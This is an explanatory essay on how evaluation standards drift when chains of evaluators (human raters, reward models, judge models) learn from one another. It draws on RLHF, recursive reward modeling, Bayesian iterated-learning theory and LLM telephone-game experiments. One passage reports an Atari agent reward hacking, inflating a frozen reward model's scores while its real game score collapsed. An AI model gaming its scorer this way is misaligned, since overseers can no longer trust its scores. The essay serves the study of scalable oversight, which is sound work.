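# How evaluation standards drift when each generation of evaluators learns from the last

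## How a standard can move when no one makes a mistake

AI developers need judgments of quality at almost every stage of their work, such as whether an answer is helpful or a summary is accurate enough to show to a user. The *evaluator* who makes these judgments may be a person, a model, or a person working with a model's help. An evaluator's *standard* is what it counts in practice as good enough, including how much weight it gives to one quality (accuracy, say) against another (brevity). Often the judgments of one round of evaluators train or guide the next round. Each round is a *generation*, and a cumulative change in the standard across time or generations is *drift*.

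A standard can drift even when every evaluator judges well. Each generation can apply its own standard carefully and differ from the previous one by too little for anyone to call it a mistake, yet these small differences can add up until the last generation has a standard far from the first. Drift can also be an improvement, since the first standard may have been too harsh or too crude.

### From comparisons to scores

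Judgments shape today's language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and use those choices to train a *reward model*, which scores answers. Finally, they have the language model generate many answers and adjust it towards the ones the reward model scores highly.

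The step from choices to scores rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on the subject, calls the backbone of reward modeling. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the gap between two scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to every score changes none of these probabilities. A reward model can therefore learn from comparisons which answers are better and by how much. Comparisons don't supply a pass mark, so anyone who uses the scores to accept or reject answers has to choose one. Each score also combines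 helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else, so the balance among these can shift while the scores look the same. Lambert adds that people's preferences drift during and after labeling, which means that a set of labels records a standard as it stood at one time.

Reward models extend a modest amount of human judgment to many more outputs. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, used about 50,000 human comparisons for roughly 300,000 episodes of training. A model that had learned from people's choices was already doing most of the judging.

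Developers can also replace the people who make the comparisons with a *judge model*, a language model that scores, ranks or criticises outputs, often guided only by written instructions. One reason is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more and a judgment from a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has a lot of noise and little bias, while AI-made preference data has little noise and a lot of bias. This matters for drift because noise tends to cancel out when a new model learns from thousands of labels, but a bias points the same way in every label, so the new model learns it.

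One generation's judgments can reach the next in several ways. A language model trained on a reward model's scores may later choose between pairs of answers, and its choices may train the reward model used to train its successor. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model picks the answer that better fits a written principle, and its picks replace human labels. Models also write *rubrics* (lists of criteria and score levels) for individual prompts, and another model marks answers against them.

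### Assistants that help to judge their successors

The most ambitious version of this arrangement, *recursive reward modeling*, predates the current generation of chatbots. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) for work that is too technical, too long or too slow in its effects for people to judge unaided. Developers train a first agent, A1, on tasks that people can judge directly. A1 then helps people judge the work of a second agent, A2, which helps them judge A3, and so on. In the paper's example, an agent is learning to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take a person far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. Each of those jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train an assistant for each.

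The scheme depends on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike later defended this assumption. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes perhaps a thousand hours or more, while reviewing it takes about twelve. Even so, two committees of reviewers agree on acceptance 77% of the time. As exceptions, he notes that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given scrawl is yours, and that an adversary can build in flaws that are very hard to spot.

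RLHF assumes that people can accurately judge what a model does. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) called this a fundamental limitation, because models would come to do things that are much harder to check, such as writing a large codebase. OpenAI planned to train models to help people evaluate other models' work, including one that summarised a book's chapters so that people could judge a summary of the whole book, and another that wrote critical comments. It said one limitation of the plan was the risk that AI assistance could "scale up or amplify even subtle inconsistencies, biases, or vulnerabilities" in the assistant.

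That risk grows with each step, as people do a smaller share of the evaluation and rely more on agents they trained earlier. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) described the steps as levels. A codebase is on level two, for example, if a person cannot find its bugs but can confirm a bug that an assistant points out. At higher levels, he said, it becomes hard to know when to trust the assistant, because it has to do things the person cannot check directly. In the 2022 essay, he proposed that people evaluate each assistance task separately, and then the larger task that depends on it, to keep the process tied to human judgment.

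Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next or whether training can dampen them. They wrote that if developers could bound how mistakes accumulate, one could argue for the whole hierarchy as in a proof by induction, where a property that holds at the first step and passes from each step to the next holds at every step. But the property has to pass on intact. If each evaluator's standard is only very nearly the same as the last one's, the small differences can add up, even if no evaluator does anything that could be called a mistake.

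### A pass mark that falls two points at a time

Suppose that every output has a quality between 0 and 100, that outputs are spread evenly over this range, and that every evaluator measures quality perfectly. The first evaluator passes everything at 70 or above. Each successor learns from the evaluator before it and ends up with a pass mark two points lower.

| Evaluator | Pass mark | Outputs that pass | Agreement with predecessor | Agreement with first evaluator |
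|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 30% | – | – |
| 1st successor | 68 | 32% | 98% | 98% |
| 2nd successor | 66 | 34% | 98% | 96% |
| 3rd successor | 64 | 36% | 98% | 94% |
| 5th successor | 60 | 40% | 98% | 90% |
| 10th successor | 50 | 50% | 98% | 80% |

An evaluator and its immediate successor disagree only about outputs that score between their pass marks. That band is two points wide and holds 2% of outputs, so they agree on the other 98%. Between the first evaluator and the tenth successor, the band is twenty points wide, and they agree on only 80%. Over the same span, the share of outputs that pass rises from 30% to 50%.

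Suppose a developer tests each new evaluator against the one it replaces and rejects any that agrees on less than 95% of outputs. All ten successors would pass, but the third would fail if the same rule were applied to agreement with the first evaluator. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, makes the related point that having language models evaluate one another can add uncertainty unless the evaluations are tied to something outside the chain, such as human judgments. An *anchor*, a fixed set of items with frozen human judgments, can serve as that outside reference.

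In any such chain, if two evaluators give different verdicts on an output, then two neighbours somewhere along the chain between them must differ on it too. The disagreement between the first and last evaluators can therefore never exceed the sum of the disagreements between neighbours, which in the example is ten times 2%. The example reaches this limit because every step goes in the same direction. If each pass mark instead moved two points up or down at random, with equal chance, the tenth successor's would on average end up only about five points from the start, and the tenth successor would agree with the first evaluator on about 95% of outputs. Consistent shifts in one direction do far more damage than random ones, which is why the bias in AI-made labels deserves more attention than the noise in human ones.

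Even a direct comparison with the first evaluator might not cause alarm. According to Leike, two human labelers agree only about 70% to 80% of the time on OpenAI's tasks, so 80% agreement could look like ordinary human disagreement, although those labelers were judging real answers and not a tidy scale. Two labelers with similar standards will each sometimes be the stricter one, but in the example the first evaluator fails every disputed output and the tenth successor passes it.

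The example also makes drift easy to detect, because it includes outputs at every level of quality. If no outputs scored between 50 and 70, the pass mark could move across that whole range without changing a verdict, and the drift would show only once such outputs began to arrive.

### What drift is not

Random errors can produce the same 98% agreement between neighbouring generations. Suppose the pass mark stays at 70 and each evaluator misjudges a random 1% of outputs. Neighbours then agree on about 98% of outputs, and so do the first evaluator and the tenth successor, because no generation passes its errors on to the next.

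A plainly wrong verdict is easy to tell apart from drift, because one case is enough to show it. If a judge model passes a program that crashes every time it runs, anyone who checks that verdict can see the fault. Checking individual verdicts does not expose a falling pass mark in the same way. An output of quality 57 fails with the first evaluator and its first six successors, then passes with the seventh successor, whose pass mark is 56. Each evaluator measured the output correctly and applied its own standard. Calling any of them wrong requires an independent reason to prefer one pass mark to another.

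Drift also differs from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a fixed scorer. Leike and colleagues show a case from Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's scores kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly rated highly. In drift, the standard itself changes, and this can happen without any agent trying to score well on it.

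However, the usual response to exploitation can cause drift. It is to keep retraining the reward model on fresh feedback, so that people can close each gap as the agent finds it, and every retraining creates a new generation of evaluator. This is harmless if the feedback comes from people whose own standard is steady. But if it comes from the previous judge, or from people who have learned to rely on that judge, the standard can drift again in every round.

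Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use "judge drift" in a second sense, for a fixed judge that loses agreement with the intended human policy because the cases reaching it change. They found that repeatedly revising the judge's instructions could restore agreement after a shift that they had induced, though no method or schedule of revision worked best everywhere. Their experiments used existing human annotations as feedback, which gave every revision a fixed target that a chain of evaluators learning from one another does not have.

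### Four routes

A standard can move in four ways. A new evaluator can learn from its predecessor's judgments and pick up any bias in them. The mix of items can change, so that an evaluator who sees mostly good or mostly bad work starts to draw the line in a different place. A person working with an assistant can adopt its standard by accepting its suggestions. And an evaluator can reread a written rule and interpret it differently.

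A standard can drift in more than one way at once. A judge model that developers retrain on its predecessor's verdicts usually also has to grade answers from newer and stronger language models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) examines how well judges trained on older answers grade newer ones. When the answers and the judge change together, scores may rise because the answers are better or because the judge is more lenient, and the scores alone cannot show which.

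The first case below isolates the first route in a mathematical model, where chains of learners drift towards what they favoured before they saw any evidence. Later cases cover language models and people judging with and without AI help. Several cases come from outside AI, partly because there is little evidence from within it. Judge models are only a few years old, and Lambert notes that outsiders cannot check whether commercial models reflect the instructions that companies gave their annotators. Examiners and universities have been judging work for much longer, and some of them kept the old scripts or decades of grades. Psychologists can change the mix of items in a laboratory while keeping everything else the same.

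## A mathematical model of learners who teach each other in a chain

In the pass-mark example, each successor was two points more lenient than its predecessor, with no reason given why the change should always run in the same direction. Research on how languages change suggests one. Children learn a language from people who once learned it themselves, a process linguists call *iterated learning*. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where this process leads when every learner draws sound inferences from what it hears. Their mathematics applies to any set of rival hypotheses, and they suggest that legends, religious concepts and social norms change in the same way. The mathematics also applies to an evaluator's standard if a new evaluator has to infer it from an earlier evaluator's verdicts.

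### One learner, one teacher

The simplest version has one learner in each generation. The first learner sees some data, settles on a hypothesis about what produced them, and produces new data from that hypothesis. The second learner sees only the new data. A sequence in which each member learns only from what the previous member produced is called a *transmission chain*. For evaluators, the hypotheses are possible standards and the data are verdicts.

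Every learner starts with the same *prior*, the probability it gives each hypothesis before it sees any data. It then updates by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h, and P(d | h) is the chance that someone who holds h would produce the data d. P(d) is the average of that chance over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. P(h | d) is the posterior probability of h given d.

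Griffiths and Kalish prefer to think of a prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before it adopts a hypothesis. The prior includes everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to reach, such as memory limits, experience in other areas and the built-in biases of a learning algorithm. For a judge model, the prior would include whatever the model learned from its training text before it saw any verdicts.

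In the main version of the model, the learner then chooses a hypothesis by *sampling*, which means choosing at random in proportion to the posterior. If the posterior for a strict standard is 80%, the learner adopts that standard 80% of the time. Psychologists have often observed people matching their choices to probabilities like this.

These steps give the probability that a learner ends up with hypothesis i when its teacher held hypothesis j:

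q(i | j) = Σ P(i | d) × P(d | j), summed over every possible data set d

The probability that a learner infers hypothesis i, given the teacher's hypothesis, is the sum, over every data set the teacher might produce, of the probability that the teacher produces it times the probability that the learner infers i from it. This depends only on the teacher's hypothesis, not on anything earlier in the chain. The sequence of hypotheses is therefore a Markov chain, and mathematicians have long known how to calculate the long-run behavior of such chains.

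### Why the chain ends at the prior

Suppose that many chains run side by side and that, in some generation, the teachers' hypotheses match the prior exactly. If the prior for j is 30%, then 30% of the teachers hold j. A learner sees data set d with probability Σ P(d | j) × P(j), summed over all hypotheses j, which is P(d). A learner who sees d adopts hypothesis i with probability P(d | i) × P(i) / P(d). The probability that a learner both sees d and adopts i is the product of these two, P(d | i) × P(i). The probabilities of all the data sets that i could produce sum to 1, so summing this product over all data sets gives P(i), the same share of learners holding i as of teachers.

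The learners' hypotheses therefore match the prior too, as will those of every later generation. By a standard theorem, if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, and the chain does not cycle through them at regular intervals, the prior is the only distribution that stays the same from one generation to the next. The chain also approaches it from any starting point. The prior is thus an *attractor*, meaning that in the long run a learner holds each hypothesis with its prior probability, whatever the first learner saw.

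Intuitively, this happens because the first learner's data enter the chain only once, while the prior enters again with every new learner. Griffiths and Kalish also found that the chain's distance from the prior shrinks geometrically. They did this by showing that the chain is a form of Gibbs sampling, a procedure statisticians use to explore complicated probability distributions, and applying known results about how fast it converges.

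The standard drifts even though each learner applies Bayes' rule correctly to verdicts its teacher really gave. It would pass down the chain unchanged only if the verdicts could never mislead the learner, meaning that a strict evaluator could never give a verdict that a lenient one might give.

### A strict evaluator and a lenient one

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator's standard is either strict or lenient. A strict evaluator fails a borderline answer with probability 0.9, and a lenient one with probability 0.1. Every learner has a prior of 0.3 for the strict standard and 0.7 for the lenient one, and sees its predecessor's verdict on one borderline answer.

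If that verdict is a fail, the posterior probability of the strict standard is 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.79. If it is a pass, the posterior is about 0.05. A strict teacher gives a fail nine times in ten, so its pupil is strict with probability 0.9 × 0.79 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.72. The same calculation for a lenient teacher gives 0.12. Applying these two probabilities repeatedly produces the first two columns below. The third column shows the same calculation for learners who each see five verdicts.

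| Generation | Chance of strict: first evaluator strict, one verdict | First evaluator lenient, one verdict | First evaluator strict, five verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1st successor | 72% | 12% | 98% |
| 2nd successor | 55% | 19% | 95% |
| 3rd successor | 45% | 24% | 93% |
| 5th successor | 35% | 28% | 89% |
| 10th successor | 30% | 30% | 79% |

When each learner sees one verdict, chains that began strict and chains that began lenient have both reached the prior of 30% by the tenth successor, so the starting standard makes almost no difference. When each learner sees five verdicts, the chain moves toward the same 30%, but it covers less than a third of the distance in ten generations and needs about twenty to cover half.

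The 30% is the approximate long-run probability that an evaluator is strict. A single chain never settles on one standard, and its evaluators keep switching between strict and lenient. Whether the drift is a loss depends on whether the first evaluator's standard was more sensible than the learners' prior. If the prior had favoured strictness, a chain that began with a lenient evaluator would have drifted towards mostly strict ones.

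### A test with people

Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested the theorem's prediction on 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. Each student saw a horizontal bar and used a slider to set the height of a matching vertical bar. In 50 training trials, the computer showed the correct height after each attempt, so the student could learn how height depended on width. The student then set heights for 50 widths, half of them new, without feedback. Those answers became the correct heights for the next student in the chain. The students did not know that their answers would train someone else.

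Each of the four starting rules had eight chains of nine students. Height rose in a straight line with width in the first rule, fell in a straight line in the second and followed a U-shaped curve in the third. The fourth paired heights and widths at random. Earlier studies had found that people learn a rising straight line most easily and tend to guess one before they have much evidence. If the theorem held for people, the chains should have ended with a rising straight line.

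Of the 32 chains, 28 reached the rising line, usually within a few generations, including chains that began with random pairs. Three ended on the falling line, and one had not settled after nine students. These exceptions fit the theory reasonably well, since a prior can give most of its weight to one hypothesis and a little to another.

The experiment is good evidence because the experimenters knew the likely prior beforehand and did not have to infer it from the result. But they acknowledged that they would need far more data to show that the chains had reached their long-run distribution, or to compare its exact shape with the prior. The result also does not show how the students chose. If they sampled, 28 chains out of 32 suggests a strong preference for the rising line. If they chose whichever rule seemed most probable, a much weaker preference could have produced the same result.

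### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

The second possibility matters for AI because, as Griffiths and Kalish note, gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, can be understood as a search for the single most probable hypothesis. A reward model trained on its predecessor's preferences may therefore behave more like a picker than a sampler. Picking also gives a learner the best chance of recovering its teacher's hypothesis, so one might expect it to slow the drift.

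In the strict and lenient example, a learner who picks the more probable standard becomes strict after a fail and lenient after a pass. Each standard then survives a generation with probability 0.9, whereas the strict one survives with probability 0.72 when learners sample. The chain settles at 50% strict for any prior between 10% and 90%, because within that range one verdict on a borderline answer outweighs the prior.

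Suppose that only half of the verdicts concern borderline answers, and the other half concern answers so bad that strict and lenient evaluators treat them alike. A verdict on one of these bad answers carries no information about the teacher's standard, so the learner relies on its prior and always picks lenient. In the long run, only about 8% of evaluators are strict. A 70% prior preference for leniency has produced a 92% lenient majority, and a 51% preference would have done the same. Samplers who saw the same mixture of verdicts would still end at 30% strict.

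Griffiths and Kalish found the same amplification in a larger simulation with 260 possible languages. Four were compositional, meaning that parts of a word matched parts of its meaning, and the other 256 paired words with meanings arbitrarily. The prior gave the two groups equal weight, so each compositional language was far more probable than each arbitrary one. When learners picked and saw only one or two examples each, arbitrary languages disappeared. They came back once learners saw three or more. When learners sampled, seeing more examples did not change the long-run shares, but chains kept the same language for longer.

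In the general case, Griffiths and Kalish showed only that a chain of pickers ends up roughly centred on the hypothesis with the highest prior. How widely the chain spreads around it depends on the noise, the amount of data and how much the hypotheses overlap. Overlap is the practical concern for evaluators, because a data set made up mostly of easy cases gives a new judge many labels but very little information about where its predecessor drew the line.

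### Learning from several teachers

A judge model's training data often pool verdicts from many people or models. Griffiths and Kalish extended their result to a large population, but assumed that each learner takes all its data from one randomly chosen member. Smith (2009) dropped that assumption in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* and found that the result no longer held.

In Smith's simplest model, an infinitely large population is divided between two languages. Each learner hears a few utterances, any of which may come from a different speaker, and then samples one language from its posterior. Learners assign the first language a prior probability of 60%, and speakers make errors 5% of the time. When each learner hears one utterance, 60% of the population ends up with the first language, as the theorem predicts. When each hears three and the languages start out equally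 common, 98% ends up with the first language. Lowering its prior to 51% hardly changes this result.

This happens because Bayesian learners who must settle on one language adopt the majority language more often than its share of the sample would suggest. Suppose a learner hears two utterances that fit the first language and one that fits the second. The evidence favours the first language by 19 to 1 (0.95 divided by 0.05), although it was only twice as common in the sample. Whichever language is ahead therefore gains more ground in each generation. The starting shares could also outweigh the prior. The language with the lower prior won if it started with more than about 55% of the population.

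In the evaluator example, if each learner sees three verdicts from three different evaluators, a population that begins entirely strict ends up about 7% strict, compared with 30% if all three verdicts come from one evaluator. A large strict majority can keep its standard when the learners' prior leans only mildly against strictness, but here the prior leans too far. Pooling labels from many judges averages out their noise, but in this model it also helps whichever standard is ahead displace the others.

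Smith cautions that his learners do not realise that their data come from different people, and suggests that the original theorem might hold for learners who do. Someone training a judge model could record which evaluator gave each verdict, which would at least make that kind of learning possible.

### Data from outside the chain

So far, learners have known nothing except what the previous generation produced. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, pointed out that people also see the things they talk about. If a learner expects its language to suit the world, then the objects around it are evidence about the language even before anyone names them. Under this assumption, and provided that each learner sees a representative sample of objects, the chain ends near

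π(h) = Σ P(h | x) × Q(x), summed over every possible set of objects x

Here Q(x) is how often the world produces the set x, and P(h | x) is the probability a learner gives h after seeing those objects without any words. The chain therefore ends at the average belief a learner would reach from the prior and the objects. If the objects carry no information about the language, this average is the prior.

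Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with made-up words for 36 squares, which varied in size and shade. In one version the sizes fell into two clumps, small and large, and in another the shades fell into a dark clump and a light one. In a control version both varied evenly. Each version had two chains of 20 people, and each chain began with a different random word for every square. By the end, the words divided the squares mainly by size in the first version and mainly by shade in the second. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 a perfect match, these final languages scored about 0.7 against the expected division and under 0.1 against the other one. The control languages matched neither. There were only two chains per version, and Perfors and Navarro called the results somewhat preliminary.

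If the answers an evaluator sees fall into a good cluster and a bad one, it may likewise come to draw the line in the gap between them, regardless of where its predecessor drew it. This is a Bayesian reason why a change in the mix of items can move a standard. But the items only show where a line would be convenient, which is no evidence about which answers ought to pass.

Verdicts from the original human do carry that information. Suppose, in the strict and lenient example, that each learner's single verdict comes from the original strict human with probability one quarter and from its predecessor otherwise, and that the learner cannot tell which. If p is the chance that the predecessor is strict, the learner is strict with probability

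0.75 × (0.12 + 0.60 × p) + 0.25 × 0.72

The first part is the ordinary chain, and the second is the link to the human. If the first evaluator is strict, the chance that an evaluator is strict falls from 100% to 72%, 59%, and 54% in successive generations, then settles at about 49%. With other proportions, it settles at a different value.

| Share of verdicts from the original strict human | Long-run chance that an evaluator is strict |
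|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| One in ten | 39% |
| One in four | 49% |
| One in two | 60% |
| All | 72% |

Taking some verdicts directly from the human limits the drift but doesn't remove it. The first few human verdicts help the most for their number. Raising their share from none to one in ten adds nine points to the chance that a learner is strict, while raising it from one in two to all adds only twelve. Even when every verdict comes from the human, that chance is only 72%, because each learner sees one verdict, which is too little to overcome the prior completely. With five human verdicts each, learners would be strict 98% of the time.

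Passing on more than verdicts could also help. Beppu and Griffiths studied chains in which each member could see data from the environment as well as something from the previous member. When members passed on only examples of their own behaviour, the chain did no better than one person learning from the environment alone. When they passed on how plausible they found each hypothesis, knowledge built up over the generations. An evaluator that passes on a graded judgment ("probably strict, based on twelve human verdicts") gives its successor more to build on than a bare pass or fail, which discards most of what the evaluator had learned.

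### How far real evaluators fit the model

The theorem requires every learner to have the same prior, but people's priors differ. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues studied mixed populations using four sets of simulations and an experiment. They found that the learners with the strongest biases pull the chain disproportionately towards themselves, so it doesn't settle at the average of the learners' priors. In the strict and lenient example, suppose four learners in five have no preference between the standards, and one in five is certain that the lenient standard is correct. The average prior for strict is 40%, but the chain settles at about 30%. This is because no evidence can change the convinced learners' minds, while the others respond to whatever verdicts they see, including those from the convinced learners.

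Navarro and colleagues conclude that experimenters should not use such chains to measure people's biases where individuals differ a lot. For evaluators, this means a few very opinionated members can shape a standard that most of the group would not have chosen. Judge models built on similar training text may have more nearly identical priors than people do, so the theorem may describe them better. But a new judge often starts from a newer language model with its own biases, so the standard the chain is moving towards can change.

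The example differs from practice most in the amount of data. Its learners see one verdict, while developers train reward models on many thousands of comparisons. The five-verdict column shows how quickly extra evidence slows the chain, and with a thousand informative verdicts a learner would almost never jump from strict to lenient. But neighbouring standards are much harder to tell apart. In the pass-mark example they differ on only 2% of items, so about 20 verdicts in a thousand help a learner choose between them. The prior still has some influence when the decision is that close, and the next learner faces another close decision, starting from the standard this one chose.

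Developers also compare a new judge with the old one, discard versions they dislike and rewrite instructions. Griffiths and Kalish left this kind of selection out of their main model and warned that it could easily disrupt the link they had found between cultural change and statistical inference. But if developers prefer judges that agree with their current taste, and reading the old judge's verdicts has shaped that taste, their choices also help pass the standard down the chain.

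## Language models passing a text down a chain

The learners in the mathematical model chose among a few hypotheses, and their prior was known in advance. A language model that rewrites a text can produce almost anything, and nobody can write down which texts it favours. But researchers can run a chain of language models and see what the text becomes.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a text written by a person, together with an instruction. They passed the output to a fresh instance of the same model with the same instruction, and continued for 50 generations. Each later instance received only the instruction and the previous instance's output. The models' weights, the numbers learned in training, never changed.

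Each chain used one of three instructions, which told the model to reword the text it received without changing the meaning (*rephrase*), write an original text inspired by it (*take inspiration*), or continue it (*continue*). The researchers tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, on 20 starting texts from scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Because models choose their words partly at random, the researchers ran every combination of model, instruction and text with five random seeds. This produced 100 chains for each model and instruction, and 1,800 in all.

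One starting text was an angry comment telling another user that he was an ignorant hypocrite and no friend. After GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times, the message still ended the friendship, but in the tone of a polite letter. After 50 rounds in which the model wrote a new text inspired by the previous one, it became an appeal for empathy and genuine connection. After 50 continuations, it was a tribute to a dead friend.

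### Four properties and a straight line

Perez and colleagues scored every text automatically on four properties:

- Toxicity is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, as estimated by a classifier that learned from comments people had labelled.
- Positivity runs from −1 to 1 and comes from a list of words rated for sentiment, plus some rules for combining them.
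- Difficulty is the Gunning-Fog index, which uses sentence length and the share of long words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs.
- Length is the number of characters.

These are crude measures, but they stay fixed, so a change in the scores has to come from the texts.

To find out where a chain was heading, the researchers plotted each text's starting value against its value 50 generations later, and fitted a straight line:

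final value = I + s × initial value

Here I is the line's intercept and s is its slope. They then assumed that the same line would apply to each further 50 generations. If s is between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly leads to the one value it leaves unchanged, I / (1 − s), which is the attractor's *position*. Its *strength* is 1 − s. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, texts keep their original values and the strength is 0. With a slope of 0, the final value doesn't depend on the starting value and the strength is 1.

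Suppose the line for positivity is 0.3 + 0.25 × initial value (these numbers are invented). The position is 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4, and the strength is 0.75. An angry text and a cheerful one would then move as follows.

| Generation | Angry text | Cheerful text |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.80 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 150 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Every 50 generations, the remaining distance to 0.4 shrinks by three quarters. If each step closed the same fraction of the remaining distance, that fraction would be less than 3%. The first step would move the angry text only from −0.80 to about −0.77, so someone who checked one step would see almost no change.

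The fitted line shows whether the final value depends on the initial one, but not whether the final texts resemble one another. For the two Llama models, final positivity had two separate peaks, and a single position can't describe both. All the lines Perez and colleagues fitted had slopes that implied an attractor, but this is weak evidence, because any slope between −1 and 1 implies one. Their better evidence comes from estimating the attractors from the first 10 generations alone and comparing them with the texts at generation 50. Judging by eye, they found that the texts had shifted towards the predicted positions.

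### What pulls hardest

For each property, the researchers also compared the distribution of values after the first generation with the distribution after each later one. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets of texts came from the same distribution. In most cases, that probability fell steadily towards zero as the chain went on. Difficulty, for example, barely changed after one generation but changed greatly over many. This steady fall was more common for *continue* and *take inspiration* than for *rephrase*.

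Testing only one step can even lead a developer to choose the model that does worse later in the chain. In chains that began with one of the texts, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but after nine generations Llama's was much less toxic.

Perez and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate the effects of instruction, property and language model on attractor strength. For each difference, the table gives the range that contains it with 95% probability, according to the statistical model.

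| Stronger attractor | Weaker attractor | Difference in strength |
|---|---|---|
| *Continue* | *Rephrase* | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| *Continue* | *Take inspiration* | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| *Take inspiration* | *Rephrase* | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Toxicity | Positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity | Difficulty | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity | Length | 0.24 to 0.47 |

Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero whatever the instruction. Positivity, difficulty and length did not differ clearly from one another in strength.

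Looser instructions probably produce stronger attractors because they carry less of the old text forward. A model that rephrases has to keep the meaning of the text it receives, while one that continues a text passes on only the new part. The mathematical chain also moved faster when each learner saw less evidence. But *continue* and *rephrase* differ in other ways too, so the researchers also tested Llama 3 8B with a single instruction, varying only how much the model should change the text, in five steps from "very minor" to "radical". The more freedom the model had, the stronger the attractors were, except for length. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, also strengthened the attractors for *rephrase* and *take inspiration*, but not for *continue*, which already left the model free.

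Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, also changed the attractors. Perez and colleagues compared Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions drifted towards shorter and more difficult texts, and they had a stronger attractor for toxicity and a weaker one for difficulty. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning strengthens attraction where people's preferences are strong and uniform, and weakens it where they vary. This is a guess, since they compared only two pairs of models, but it would mean that developers' choices partly determine where a chain ends up.

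### Longer chains and newer models

The models in the telephone game date from 2023 and 2024. Later experiments have mostly used chains to study different questions, and their results support the general pattern with some qualifications.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a £50,000 car. After 10 round trips through Thai, Llama 3.1 8B had changed this to a bus being fined $50,000, and after 100, to a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation. In chains that mixed four languages and two models, only about 5% of the claims in the text still matched the original after 10 rounds. Tighter instructions preserved more of the facts. At a temperature near zero, a chain through French lost a little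 accuracy in the first two rounds and then held steady.

Chains can also end in a loop. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) asked four models to rephrase single sentences 50 times. When a model always chose the most probable next word, it usually fell into a short cycle. Qwen2.5 7B kept alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Adding randomness to the word choice delayed the repeats and produced many more distinct sentences. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar loops within 15 rounds of paraphrasing, in both open and commercial models.

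*Mutation Without Variation* by Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested the most recent models, having each one change a small computer program 300 times. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 50 differently worded instructions, 87% of the chains produced fewer than 20 distinct program structures. A conventional method that replaced parts of the program at random produced about 143. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six distinct programs, while GPT-5 Mini almost never repeated itself when it reasoned before answering. The comparisons between models rest on one chain for each model and instruction, so they are weak evidence about any particular model.

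Variety in a chain's output is poor evidence that the chain isn't drifting. Gurkan and colleagues found the least convergence when the instruction asked for "exploratory modifications", with an average of 269 distinct programs against 44 to 52 for three more cautious wordings. This seems to contradict the telephone game study by Perez and colleagues, but they measured where a chain's texts lay on a scale, while Gurkan and colleagues counted how often a chain repeated itself. A chain that writes a new cheerful story at every step never repeats itself, but it can still have reached its attractor for positivity.

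### When the model is retrained on its own output

In all of these chains the text changes and the model stays the same. If developers train each new model on text that the previous model wrote, the model changes too. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known account of the possible result, which they called *model collapse*, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare kinds of output disappear over the generations, and the remaining output concentrates on the most likely kinds.

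An unusual phrase can disappear from a chain of models without any bias. If one text in a thousand contains the phrase, and each new model trains on a thousand texts from its predecessor, the chance that the phrase is missing from the sample is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A model trained without the phrase is less likely to produce it, so its successor has even less chance to learn it.

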